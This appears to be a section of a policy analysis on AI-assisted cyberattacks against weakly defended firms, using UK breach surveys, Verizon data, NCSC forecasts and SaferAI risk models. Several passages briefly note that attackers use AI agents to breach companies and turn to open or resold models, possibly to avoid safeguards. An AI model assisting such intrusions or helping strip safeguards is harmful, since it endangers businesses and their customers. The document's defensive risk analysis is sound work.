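The research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to match the UK business population. The sample contained 1,154 micro businesses (1 to 9 employees), 507 small (10 to 49), 296 medium (50 to 249) and 155 large (250 or more). Ipsos excluded sole traders and businesses with no IT or online presence.

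Most UK businesses are micro businesses, so the figures for all businesses mainly reflect them. In the past year, 43% of all businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 42% of micro businesses and 69% of large ones.

### Which protections are missing

Murphy and Stone base part of their argument about trailing-edge organisations on three figures, quoted correctly, from the previous edition, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025). In that survey, 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% required two-factor authentication for at least some access, and 19% had trained staff in cyber security in the past year. The 2026 figures are 34%, 47% and 19%. DSIT lists only the rise in two-factor authentication as significant, and it came largely from micro businesses, where the share rose from 35% to 43%.

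Larger firms are much more likely to have each protection:

| Protection, 2026 edition | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy to apply security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Any two-factor authentication | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Staff training in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| Security monitoring tools or monitoring of users | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
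| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 51% | 70% |

Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic security. Its five areas are firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and patching.

These figures are self-reported, and the people answering are rarely specialists. Only 3% of micro businesses had someone in an IT role looking after cyber security, and in small businesses an office manager most often did it. Whether a firm has a patching policy is also a weak guide to whether it patches, since it may ignore the policy or may not need one because its updates are automatic.

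Murphy and Stone take the 2025 figures as a sign that company leaders don't expect a damaging attack. That fits the 30% of micro businesses that called cyber security a low priority. But 72% of all businesses called it a high priority for senior management, and some of them may lack the money for it. One small health and social care business told DSIT's interviewers that in the current economy it couldn't just spend £18,000 on new computers.

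Size is also an imperfect guide to which businesses are on the trailing edge. A quarter of large businesses reported having no policy to patch within two weeks, and one large manufacturer said its machines relied on old software that would not meet the Cyber Essentials standard. Murphy and Stone's description of legacy systems and slow procedures may fit that manufacturer better than a new firm that runs entirely on online services.

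Many small firms also outsource their cyber security. An external company handled it for 44% of micro businesses, 64% of small ones and 70% of medium ones, but only 42% of large ones. Some of these providers monitor their clients' systems around the clock, so a firm with no security staff may still have an active defender. But a breach of the provider can also expose its clients. The head of operations at one small business told interviewers for the UK government in 2025 that its provider controlled all its servers, and that any breach there "would be potentially a breach for us as well".

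### Comparing micro businesses with large ones

In the 2026 survey, 42% of micro businesses and 69% of large ones reported at least one breach or attack. For cyber crime, DSIT's narrower category for offences involving unauthorised access or damage, the figures were 17% and 48%. Large businesses were about 1.6 times as likely as micro businesses to report a breach or attack and 2.8 times as likely to report a crime. The margin of error is roughly 3 percentage points for micro businesses and 8 for large ones, too small to explain either difference.

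Small firms look safer in these figures partly because they have fewer employees. A firm counts as attacked if it receives even one fraudulent email, and a company with 250 employees has nearly 28 times as many inboxes as one with nine.

Differences in detection explain another part of the gap. DSIT warns that smaller organisations may report fewer breaches because they monitor less and miss more of them. If intruders got into 10% of firms of every size, but large firms noticed 90% of intrusions and micro firms noticed 30%, the survey would find a breach rate of 9% among large firms and 3% among micro firms, even if every firm answered honestly.

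Ransomware should be less prone to this problem, because a victim can hardly miss a demand for money. In the survey, 7% of large businesses said ransomware had targeted their devices, compared with 1% of businesses overall, which suggests some of the difference is real. But the question also covers failed attempts, and a firm with better monitoring will notice more of those.

Excluding phishing, 6% of large businesses and 3% of all businesses experienced cyber crime. A year earlier the figure for large businesses was 15%. DSIT considers the fall significant, but 6% of a sample of 155 is only about nine companies, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

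### What counts as a breach

The same survey can support a headline that nearly half of businesses suffered a breach or attack, or one that very few did:

| What happened in the past 12 months | Share of UK businesses |
|---|---|
| Any breach or attack noticed, including failed attempts | 43% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% |
| A breach or attack with a negative outcome, such as lost money, data or access | About 8% |
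| Fraud resulting from a breach or attack | 3% |
| Any cyber crime other than phishing | 3% |
| Ransomware with a ransom demand | 1% |

The 8% comes from DSIT's finding that 19% of the businesses that noticed a breach or attack suffered a negative outcome. The categories overlap, so the rows don't sum to the total.

Phishing accounts for most of the difference between the top and bottom of the table. DSIT counts a fraudulent email as an attack even if the employee who receives it deletes it. Among businesses reporting any breach or attack, 88% reported phishing and 51% reported nothing else. The survey counts a phishing email as a cyber crime if someone engages with it, for example by opening an attachment. It also counts phishing emails aimed at a specific organisation or person, so some of these crimes are emails that nobody opened.

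DSIT estimates that UK businesses experienced 5.19 million cyber crimes in the year. Nearly 99% were phishing, which leaves about 70,000 other cyber crimes. A small number of firms have a large effect on the overall total. The median victim reported three crimes, but the mean was 19 because 5% of victims reported a hundred or more.

Counts of phishing attempts depend on how well an organisation can detect them. One large company told interviewers that it knew it blocked over 1,000 attempts a week because it had software to count them. DSIT could not tell whether the increase that larger organisations described came from more attacks or from better detection tools.

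Verizon uses a much stricter definition, counting an event as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. A deleted phishing email therefore never qualifies. This changes which attacks look most important. In the full edition of Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), attackers got into small and medium-sized organisations by exploiting a vulnerability in 26% of breaches, using stolen login details in 13% and phishing in 9%.

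Phishing is thus the attack small firms see most often, but it is a fairly uncommon known way into those that lose data. Most phishing presumably fails, and when it works, investigators may find only that the attacker later used a stolen password. Evaluators would put phishing first if they relied on DSIT's headline count, but would give more weight to unpatched software if they used Verizon's breach data.

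### Breach reports without a denominator

Verizon defines a small business as one with fewer than 1,000 employees, so a company with 600 staff counts as small in Verizon's figures but large in DSIT's.

Verizon's small-business records cover 7,256 incidents, of which 7,152, or nearly 99%, were confirmed breaches, compared with about 71% in the whole Verizon dataset. Outsiders seeking money caused essentially all of the small-business breaches. But in the UK survey, some businesses reported attacks that only slowed or blocked their websites, and others reported staff opening files they shouldn't have. Small firms clearly have such incidents too, but they seem to contact Verizon's contributors mainly after a serious attack by criminals. The contributors include forensic investigators, police forces and insurance brokers, whom a small firm would rarely call about anything minor.

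Verizon also reports that about 96% of the ransomware victims whose size it knew were small or medium-sized. Nearly all businesses have fewer than 1,000 employees, so businesses of that size would make up nearly all victims even if attackers chose at random. The 96% figure is therefore not evidence that small firms run a higher risk.

The percentage could even be consistent with small firms being safer than large ones. If ransomware hit 96 small firms and 4 large ones in an economy with 99,000 small firms and 1,000 large ones, small firms would be 96% of the victims. But only about one in 1,000 small firms would have been hit, compared with one in 250 large ones. To work out the risk, an evaluator would need a denominator, the number of firms of each size that could have ended up in Verizon's records, and nobody knows that number.

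In an appendix to the Verizon report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that ransomware's 48% share of breaches does not mean that any given organisation has a 48% chance of being hit. An attack enters the dataset only if it succeeds, someone notices it, the record is detailed enough and a contributor has access to it. Verizon adds that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many cases are available.

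Verizon's 96% and DSIT's higher ransomware rate among large businesses are therefore compatible, because Verizon reports the sizes of the victims, while DSIT reports the share of firms of each size that were victims. DSIT's measure is closer to what an evaluator needs to estimate how exposed a typical small firm is. Verizon's records are more useful for learning how attackers got in, because each one describes a confirmed attack.

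### What insurance claims would miss

Insurers know how many policies they have sold, so their claims data could give a true incident rate, but only for insured firms and only for incidents that lead to a claim.

In the 2026 survey, 47% of businesses said they had some insurance against cyber risks, mostly as part of a wider policy. Only 8% of micro businesses had a dedicated cyber policy, compared with 32% of large ones. Of all businesses, 22% didn't know whether they had any cover. Insured firms may be better defended than uninsured ones. Some organisations told DSIT that they needed a Cyber Essentials certificate to get an affordable policy.

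In interviews for the 2025 edition, the UK government found that insured organisations rarely claimed on their policies, even when they were eligible. The head of cyber security at one large business said its incidents had never been big enough to justify the excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays) and the higher premiums after a claim. One charity consulted its insurer about near misses and small breaches without making a formal claim. In the 2026 survey, only about half of insured businesses said they told their insurer about breaches or attacks, or would do so.

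Claims data therefore leave out most of the small incidents in DSIT's survey and underrepresent micro businesses, which make up most of the business population. Claims could rise because attacks increased, because more firms bought cover, or because insurers made claiming easier.

### How badly attacks hurt

Being attacked more often is different from suffering more when it happens. DSIT asked firms what their most disruptive breach or attack had cost them, including staff time and indirect costs:

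| Cost of the most disruptive breach or attack | Micro and small | Medium and large |
|---|---|---|
| Median, all breaches and attacks | £0 | £30 |
| Costliest 5% of cases, at least | £4,000 | £10,000 |
| Median, where there was a negative outcome | £560 | £570 |
| Costliest 10% with a negative outcome, at least | £10,000 | £83,600 |

Most attacks cost firms of any size little or nothing. When a breach or attack did have a negative outcome, the median cost was almost identical in the two groups, and DSIT found no difference by size in how often this happened. The costs differ mainly in the worst cases. The £83,600 figure is uncertain, though, because only 47 medium and large firms had a negative outcome, and the figure depends on about five of them.

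A smaller loss can be a heavier burden when the firm is also smaller. A loss of £10,000 at a firm with ten employees is £1,000 per person, while £83,600 at a firm with 250 employees is about £330 per person. Recovery also seems to be getting harder for the smallest firms. The share of micro businesses that recovered within a day of their most disruptive breach or attack fell from 92% to 86% in a year.

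The survey probably misses the worst cases, because firms that closed after an attack can't take part. Most organisations told interviewers that tracking the cost of attacks wasn't a priority, and those that did track it often counted little beyond staff time. DSIT says a survey of this size cannot reliably measure rare, very expensive incidents, and it has stopped publishing mean costs for that reason.

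Verizon's records, by contrast, cover organisations of all sizes whose cases were serious enough to enter the dataset. Among ransomware victims who paid, the median payment was $139,875, far above anything in DSIT's table, but 69% of victims didn't pay. Multiplying that payment by the number of UK businesses that noticed an attack would overstate their losses, since most of them noticed only an email.

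Attacks on other companies can also harm small firms. According to Verizon, the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks, affected about 5,000 organisations and caused an estimated £1.9 billion in losses. A count of breaches would record one large victim and omit any small supplier that lost orders as a result.

### What an evaluator can learn from the figures

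The statistics are most useful for checking whether a test network resembles real ones. Nobody was monitoring AISI's ranges, and about half of UK businesses reported having neither security monitoring tools nor any monitoring of users. Some of those businesses may have a provider that monitors for them, while some businesses that do have tools may ignore the alerts. An unmonitored range may be a reasonable stand-in for many small firms, though it is a poor one for a bank.

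The figures also show that few companies are thoroughly hardened. The UK government's guidance for medium and large organisations sets out ten areas of cyber security, including patching, monitoring and supplier risk. Only 3% of all businesses, and 30% of large ones, had taken the actions that DSIT checked for in all ten areas.

However, separate percentages don't show which weaknesses occur together. In the 2026 survey, 66% of businesses did not report a two-week patching policy and 53% did not report two-factor authentication. The share that reported neither could be anywhere from 19% to 53%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. A firm with both weaknesses may be far easier to breach than a firm with one. DSIT's figure for Cyber Essentials shows that about three-quarters of businesses lack controls in at least one of the five areas, but it doesn't show which areas.

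The statistics also don't show how likely a given AI system is to succeed. A firm without a policy doesn't necessarily have an exploitable flaw, and the survey doesn't record which software a firm runs or what an intruder could reach from the internet. Breach rates don't show this either, because they combine how often attackers try with how often they succeed. If 3% of firms suffer a break-in, attackers may have tried every firm and failed 97% of the time, or tried only 3% and succeeded every time. In the first case, most firms have defences that work, and a more capable model could beat them. In the second, most firms haven't been tested, so attacks that merely take less effort to launch could do great damage.

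Both sources also describe a period before the most capable current models. Verizon's incidents run to the end of October 2025 and DSIT's interviews to December 2025. DSIT saw no general rise in attacks or cyber crime at that point, but the NCSC reported its marked rise in AI-assisted attacks almost a year later. The 2026/2027 edition of the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey*, now under way, may give the first indication of whether that rise has reached ordinary firms, though it can only count attacks that firms noticed.

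## How attackers choose among weak and strong targets

As well as weak defences, attackers consider what they could gain, how much work the attack would take, whether they have the skill, and how likely the police are to catch them, so the number of weakly defended organisations differs from the number of likely victims.

### What makes a target worth attacking

Murphy and Stone draw on Herley (2012), who concluded that attackers rationally choose targets where a successful break-in is very likely to make money. A firm with an old server, no data worth selling and no money for a ransom may be easy to breach but still a poor target.

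Attackers also consider what an attempt costs, so software that lowers the cost can make a firm worth attacking even if its defences and the attack's success rate stay the same. Suppose attacks on a certain kind of small firm succeed 10% of the time and bring in £5,000 when they do, an average of £500 per attempt. If an attempt takes two days, and the attacker could earn £400 a day doing something else, it loses £300 on average. If software does nearly all the work for £50, the same attempt makes £450 on average.

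An attacker may pass up a profitable attack if another would earn more for the same time. Suppose an attacker works 200 days a year. Attacking a large company takes 50 days and brings in £500,000 on average, counting failures. Attacking a small firm takes two days and brings in £2,000. Attacking large companies therefore earns ten times as much per day. If ten of them are within reach, attacking them all would take 500 days, so the attacker never gets round to small firms.

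Now suppose AI makes both kinds of attack ten times faster. Attacking large companies still earns ten times as much per day, but attacking all ten now takes only 50 days. The attacker has 150 days left, enough for 750 attacks on small firms. The attacker still prefers large companies but has run out of them. If a hundred large companies were within reach, the attacker would still have no time for small firms. The effect of faster attacks on small firms therefore depends partly on how many better targets remain, and AI may add to those by making well-defended companies easier to breach.

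The risk of arrest also deters some attackers. Murphy and Stone explain that investigators often identify hackers by human traces, such as reused code or the hours they work. Suspects abroad can then be extradited, and some governments restrain their own hackers to avoid diplomatic trouble. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove many of these traces, at least until investigators develop new methods.

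They also consider the objection that attackers deliberately hold back for fear of causing enough damage to force a government response. They reply that restraint gets harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't reliably predict the damage. For example, the group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages. Fear of a government response also explains why attackers would spare pipelines better than why they would spare small firms, since attacks on small firms rarely provoke one.

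### Why trailing-edge organisations escaped

In Murphy and Stone's view, a shortage of skilled attackers protected trailing-edge organisations. There were few of them because most steps of an attack needed human judgement, and well-paid software jobs drew away many of the people who could have done the work. Each quiet year gave company leaders another reason not to spend more on security. Cheaper attacks would remove this protection much faster than firms could replace it, because modernising old systems can take years and security staff are already scarce.

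Murphy and Stone's evidence for a shortage of skilled attackers is indirect. They cite research on the internal workings of Conti, a ransomware group that listed job openings requiring considerable training, and a 2017 study in which turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. Both suggest that skilled labour was valuable to attackers. To show that the shortage limited the number of attacks, Murphy and Stone point out that vulnerable companies far outnumber trained attackers. But that would also be true if most of those companies were not worth attacking. In that case, AI would expose only the firms whose potential payoff exceeds the remaining costs of an attack.

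After breaking in, a criminal still has to find something valuable, get paid and move the money, and Verizon found that most ransomware victims don't pay. Murphy and Stone point out that AI can also help find the valuable parts of stolen data. But if negotiating and collecting payments still take human time, the shortage of labour will move to those steps.

Murphy and Stone's best-documented case is Equifax, which shows that a trailing-edge organisation can be very large. In March 2017, the American credit reporting agency received a warning about a serious flaw and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers whom they identify as Chinese state actors broke in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the breach. It had not carried out the recommendations of an audit years earlier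 to automate patching and keep an accurate inventory of its systems.

Equifax had the weak defences typical of firms that lag in security, but its data was valuable enough to attract attackers long before AI made attacks easier. A shortage of attackers would mostly have protected firms that were both poorly defended and unimportant, and easier attacks would newly expose those same firms.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes a similar argument under the name "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees, for example, faces little risk of a targeted expert attack because the experts have more valuable targets, not because its defences are good. Irregular adds that scarcity also protects large companies, which can plan for a limited number of serious attempts because few groups can sustain an attack on a hardened network. If AI makes the difficult steps easy, small firms become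 worthwhile targets and large ones face more attempts, which generate more alerts than their analysts can handle.

The two arguments concern different attacks. Irregular mainly worries that expert attacks will become available for use on ordinary firms, while many of the firms Murphy and Stone describe could be breached by much simpler attacks. Irregular's evidence comes from its own tests of AI models, which show that hard technical steps are getting cheaper but not that criminals have changed their targets. Irregular also sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

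### When more effort helps the defender

AI can also help defenders find flaws. Murphy and Stone report Garfinkel and Dafoe's (2019) conclusion that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase tends to help the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels.

The reason is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, each side finds the same share of them independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only those flaws that the defender has missed:

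| Share of flaws each side finds | Found by the attacker | Already fixed by the defender | Left for the attacker to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 98 | 1 |

When an attacker and a defender each find only a few of a system's flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra searching gives the attacker more to use. Once both find nearly all the flaws, the defender has already fixed almost everything the attacker finds. Murphy and Stone note that real systems follow this pattern less neatly, because flaws differ in importance and updates keep adding new ones.

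The main objection is to applying the result to firms that don't keep up. If the attacker's share of flaws found rises to 90% while the defender's stays at 10%, the attacker can use 81 flaws instead of 9. The result may therefore describe Google fairly well but a neglected small firm badly. Such a firm can benefit from Google's work only if it installs the fixes.

The record number of patches in 2026 could therefore help firms that patch quickly but leave slower firms worse off than if nobody had found the flaws. Each published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and Murphy and Stone argue that AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit that information.

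### The soft-target forecast

The NCSC has made a forecast much like Murphy and Stone's. In a March 2026 post on the agency's blog, Paul J and Alan Steer said AI would let attackers scale up attacks on "soft" targets sooner than on "hard" ones, according to a summary in LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. The summary puts the cost of one attempt on a 32-step simulated company network at about £65 and says that money, more than expertise, was becoming the limiting factor. No public model had yet completed that network.

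According to the same summary, AI attacks are fairly easy to detect where monitoring is good. That would help explain why attackers go after weak targets first, since being easy to detect matters little at a firm with no monitoring.

The idea predates the blog post. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. It predicted a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with AI-assisted attackers and a large proportion that did not. It also called fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish unlikely by 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy suggest that this last forecast underestimated what models can do, though results on a simulated network are not evidence of a real attack.

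In November 2026, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extended the agency's projections to 2028. In its annual review that month, the agency called it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, as Martin reported. It also expected China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. These forecasts cover important targets and powerful attackers, which are only part of the soft-target question.

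Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reported a June forecast by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, that hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* describes the same forecast as "likely". Large firms also have old technology, as Equifax shows, so the forecast applies to weak systems in organisations of any size.

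In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' basic goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If so, criminals will still seek money, and firms that can't be made to pay will remain poor targets even when attacks are cheap.

### Have attacks increased?

In January 2024, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. By December 2025, DSIT's survey had found no general rise in attacks. This is some evidence against the forecast, though AI could have increased some kinds of attack while others declined.

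The first months after the big improvements in models were also quiet. *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) reported in July that the NCSC had not yet detected attacks by fully autonomous AI. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, without a comparable rise in attacks. As of 3 November, experts still had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws.

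Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This could be consistent with the earlier reports. The surge in patches was for newly discovered flaws, while the attacks used familiar weaknesses. AI-assisted attacks can also increase without the total rising, if the same attackers switch to AI tools. The rise may also have become clear only as victims' reports came in. Martin's account of the agency's findings contains no counts, so we can't tell from it whether the total number of attacks has risen.

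The agency said the tools used in these attacks gave attackers no abilities beyond those they typically had. The advantages over human attackers working without AI were speed, thoroughness, low cost and the ability to learn immediately from failure. These advantages fit Murphy and Stone's argument because they save labour without requiring new kinds of attack. BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with the intelligence agency GCHQ, likewise describes AI as mainly making attacks faster, not more sophisticated.

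### Whom AI-assisted attackers have hit

There is little evidence about the victims. The NCSC said that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, but Martin's report doesn't give their sizes or describe their defences. The only victim it names is the European Commission, which attackers compromised in October, reportedly with one of the AI attack programs the agency was warning about. This one large, well-known victim is weak evidence about the others, because a breach at the Commission is much more likely to make international news than a breach at a small accountancy firm.

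Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that the attackers used automation to look for weaknesses across organisations' internet-facing services "in quick succession". Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for further work by people or AI agents.

An attacker who can check thousands of systems with little effort doesn't need to choose a victim in advance. They can try them all and then decide which successful break-ins are worth more time. Weak defences would then largely determine who gets breached, and the target's value would determine whether the attacker continues. If attackers abandon most break-ins at small firms, those firms could be breached much more often without a similar rise in serious losses. The inexperienced attacker who breached 14 companies with AI agents shows that one person can reach many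 victims this way, but a single case can't show how common this has become.

### Why a larger rise might be delayed or hidden

Criminal groups may just need time to obtain suitable models, build software around them and work out how to make money from the results. The rise that began in September 2026 fits this explanation, since it involved cheap open models rather than the most capable ones. But this is weak evidence, because a delay of unknown length would fit a rise at almost any time.

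Under-reporting could hide a rise in attacks if the additional attacks fall mainly on firms that notice a smaller share of them, as Murphy and Stone predict. If firms always missed the same share, a doubling of attacks would still double the number they reported. But suppose attackers hit 100 large firms, which notice 90% of attacks, and 100 small ones, which notice 30%. The firms notice 120 attacks. If attackers then hit another 100 small firms, attacks rise by half, but the number noticed rises only by a quarter, to 150. No published study has tested whether this happened in 2026. Even ransomware could be undercounted, because victims may keep quiet about it.

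Safeguards on commercial models may also have slowed attackers down. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request. The NCSC found that attackers relied on open models and illegally resold access. They may have done so to avoid safeguards, although price could be the reason instead. The finding also suggests that safeguards are more likely to delay attacks than prevent them, because anyone with the skill can remove an open model's safeguards.

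Defenders are using AI too. The British government tested frontier AI on its own networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical, according to Martin's report of 3 November. The NCSC has £70 million for a centre that will look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. The NCSC believes defenders will keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems and can change them. But most of this work is still to come, so it can do little to explain the lack of attacks so far.

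Weak firms will probably benefit from defensive AI later than others. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, explained in September why defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but a successful defence often produces no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a faulty patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action, and a firm with no security staff has nobody to do that. Murphy and Stone add that inventory and network monitoring tools have to fit each company's unusual mix of systems, which makes them expensive for the firms that most need them.

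We can't distinguish between these explanations with the evidence available. Delay and the growing availability of models without safeguards fit the timing of the November report best. Under-reporting deserves more attention than it has had, because it would hide the attacks that Murphy and Stone expect to increase.

### Counting firms, attacks or harm

An evaluator who wants realistic test targets has to decide what those targets should represent, and the choice matters a great deal. For example, suppose a population has 990 small firms and 10 large ones. Attackers target each small firm once a year and each large firm 30 times, and a breach costs a small firm £10,000 and a large firm £1 million.

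| What the evaluator counts | Small firms | Large firms | Small firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| Attacks in a year | 990 | 300 | 77% |
| Loss if every firm had one breach | £9.9 million | £10 million | 50% |

If a test weights targets by the number of firms, small firms count for nearly all of the score, including many that no attacker would bother with. Using attack counts instead reflects attackers' preferences, but the available figures mostly show what attackers preferred when skilled labour was scarce. If Murphy and Stone are right, weak firms will face a larger share of attacks next year than they did last year, so a test based on last year's attacks would miss much of the change that AI brings.

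Counting possible harm gives more weight to rare but serious events, and the result depends on whose losses the evaluator includes. The WannaCry malware of 2017, which spread by itself among computers that lacked a two-month-old patch, caused more than $4 billion in losses but earned its creators only about $250,000 in ransom. An attacker's profit can therefore be a very poor guide to the damage. In the Equifax breach, much of the potential harm fell on people whose records the company held, and Murphy and Stone note that companies rarely pay for such harm in full. If an evaluator includes losses to outsiders, a small company that holds other people's data or supplies an essential service could matter more than a much larger one that does neither.

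## Risk models that take the target into account

Weighting targets by harm requires a model of how attacks lead to damage. In December 2025 a team led by the nonprofit SaferAI published nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The co-authors included researchers from RAND and Irregular, as well as Lukošiūtė's co-author Adam Swanda. The team calls its results illustrative and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

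### Nine kinds of attack

SaferAI defined each scenario by an attacker, a target and a method. It graded attackers on a five-level RAND scale, which runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

| Scenario | Attacker level | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect payments | 1 | Small and medium-sized organisations |
| Data theft and extortion | 2 | Small and medium-sized organisations with valuable data |
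| Stealing logins to sell | 2 | Small and medium-sized companies |
| Flooding a service until it stops working | 3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies |
| Ransomware, smaller company | 3 | 75 to 250 employees |
| Ransomware, large company | 3 | Many hundreds to a few thousand employees |
| Sabotage, smaller infrastructure | 4 | Regional electricity distributor |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure | 4 | Electricity company serving several states |
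| Espionage | 5 | Major defence contractor |

The team favoured attacks that have been common, dropped unrealistic combinations, and kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. When it later modelled the nine scenarios, it found that AI raised the risk in seven. Because of how the team chose the scenarios, that result doesn't mean AI raises the risk of most kinds of attack.

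Each scenario assumes a single level of security for each type of target. For the ransomware victims, this level comes from a US government scale of cybersecurity maturity. The smaller company is mostly at level 1 and the large one mostly at level 2, though both are one level higher in some areas.

The team considered modelling one typical network for each type of target, but decided this would miss how much AI's effect varies between networks, so it asked for estimates covering the whole type instead. These estimates don't rely on one network, but the estimators have to average across networks in their heads, and nobody can see which networks they had in mind.

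### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

In each scenario, the expected annual damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. SaferAI divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so estimators give the chance that each step succeeds assuming the previous one worked, and the model multiplies these chances.

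The team first estimated these values for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. To model the effect of AI, it reviewed more than 20 benchmarks and chose Cybench, which consists of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team tied each uncertain factor to one of these benchmarks. It asked, for example, how likely a specific attacker would be to complete a given step against a specific target with help from an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

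Some of these links are weak. The team linked ransom size to Cybench because some Cybench tasks involve cryptography, but acknowledged that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

The risk model compares the baseline with two levels of AI. One represents the best published scores as of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The other is a hypothetical AI that "saturates" the benchmarks, meaning it reliably solves even their hardest tasks.

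SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them. This took so much work that the experts covered only the scenario of ransomware at a smaller company. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates in the roles of five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

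Claude also estimated the scenario that the human experts had covered. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times Claude's. Claude may therefore have underestimated the risk in the other eight scenarios, but there are no true values to show whose estimates were closer.

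To combine the estimates, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly picks one estimator at random, draws a value for every factor from that estimator's ranges, and multiplies the values. Taking all the values in a draw from the same estimator preserves any tendency that estimator has to guess high or low. The spread of the results shows how unsure the estimators were about average annual damage, not how much damage would vary from year to year.

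### Ransomware at a smaller company

The victim in this scenario has 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million, so it is much larger than most businesses in DSIT's survey. The attackers are groups of about ten people who use ransomware supplied by a bigger criminal organisation.

SaferAI started with about 700 such partners of ransomware organisations. It assumed that 200 were groups of the right size, 80 of those attacked companies like this one, 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and about 10 of the 32 got in through flaws in internet-facing software. Several of these steps rest on weak data. For example, sources disagreed widely about how many attackers both steal and encrypt data, and the team used the figure that was easiest to apply.

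The number of attempts was even harder to estimate, because almost nobody records failed attacks. An estimate based on how much work a group could do gave 150 attempts a year. One based on past successes gave 350, and one based on how often a group would need a payment to stay motivated gave 400. The team settled on 200.

Multiplying the most likely values for each step gives a 6.4% chance of success without AI. A successful attack costs the victim $815,000 on average, with $650,000 going to recovery and $165,000 to the ransom. The ransom average includes the 70% of victims who pay nothing. With 10 groups making 200 attempts each, the damage comes to about $102 million a year worldwide.

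The table shows how Claude expected AI to change some of the inputs. Each entry gives the most likely value, followed by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Input | Baseline | October 2025 AI | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
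| Chance of running the attackers' software | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5m) | $703,000 ($279,000–$1.8m) | $761,000 ($381,000–$1.5m) |

The ranges are far wider than the differences between the columns. In the simulation, the most likely total was $103 million a year with October 2025 AI (range $9 million to $1.7 billion) and $196 million with the stronger AI (range $30 million to $2.9 billion).

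The $103 million estimate isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline is the product of the most likely value of each input, while the $103 million is the most common value in a heavily skewed set of simulated totals. The same mismatch makes the chance of success appear to fall from 6.4% to 1.6%. When the team compared simulated averages for both cases, AI increased the risk in this scenario.

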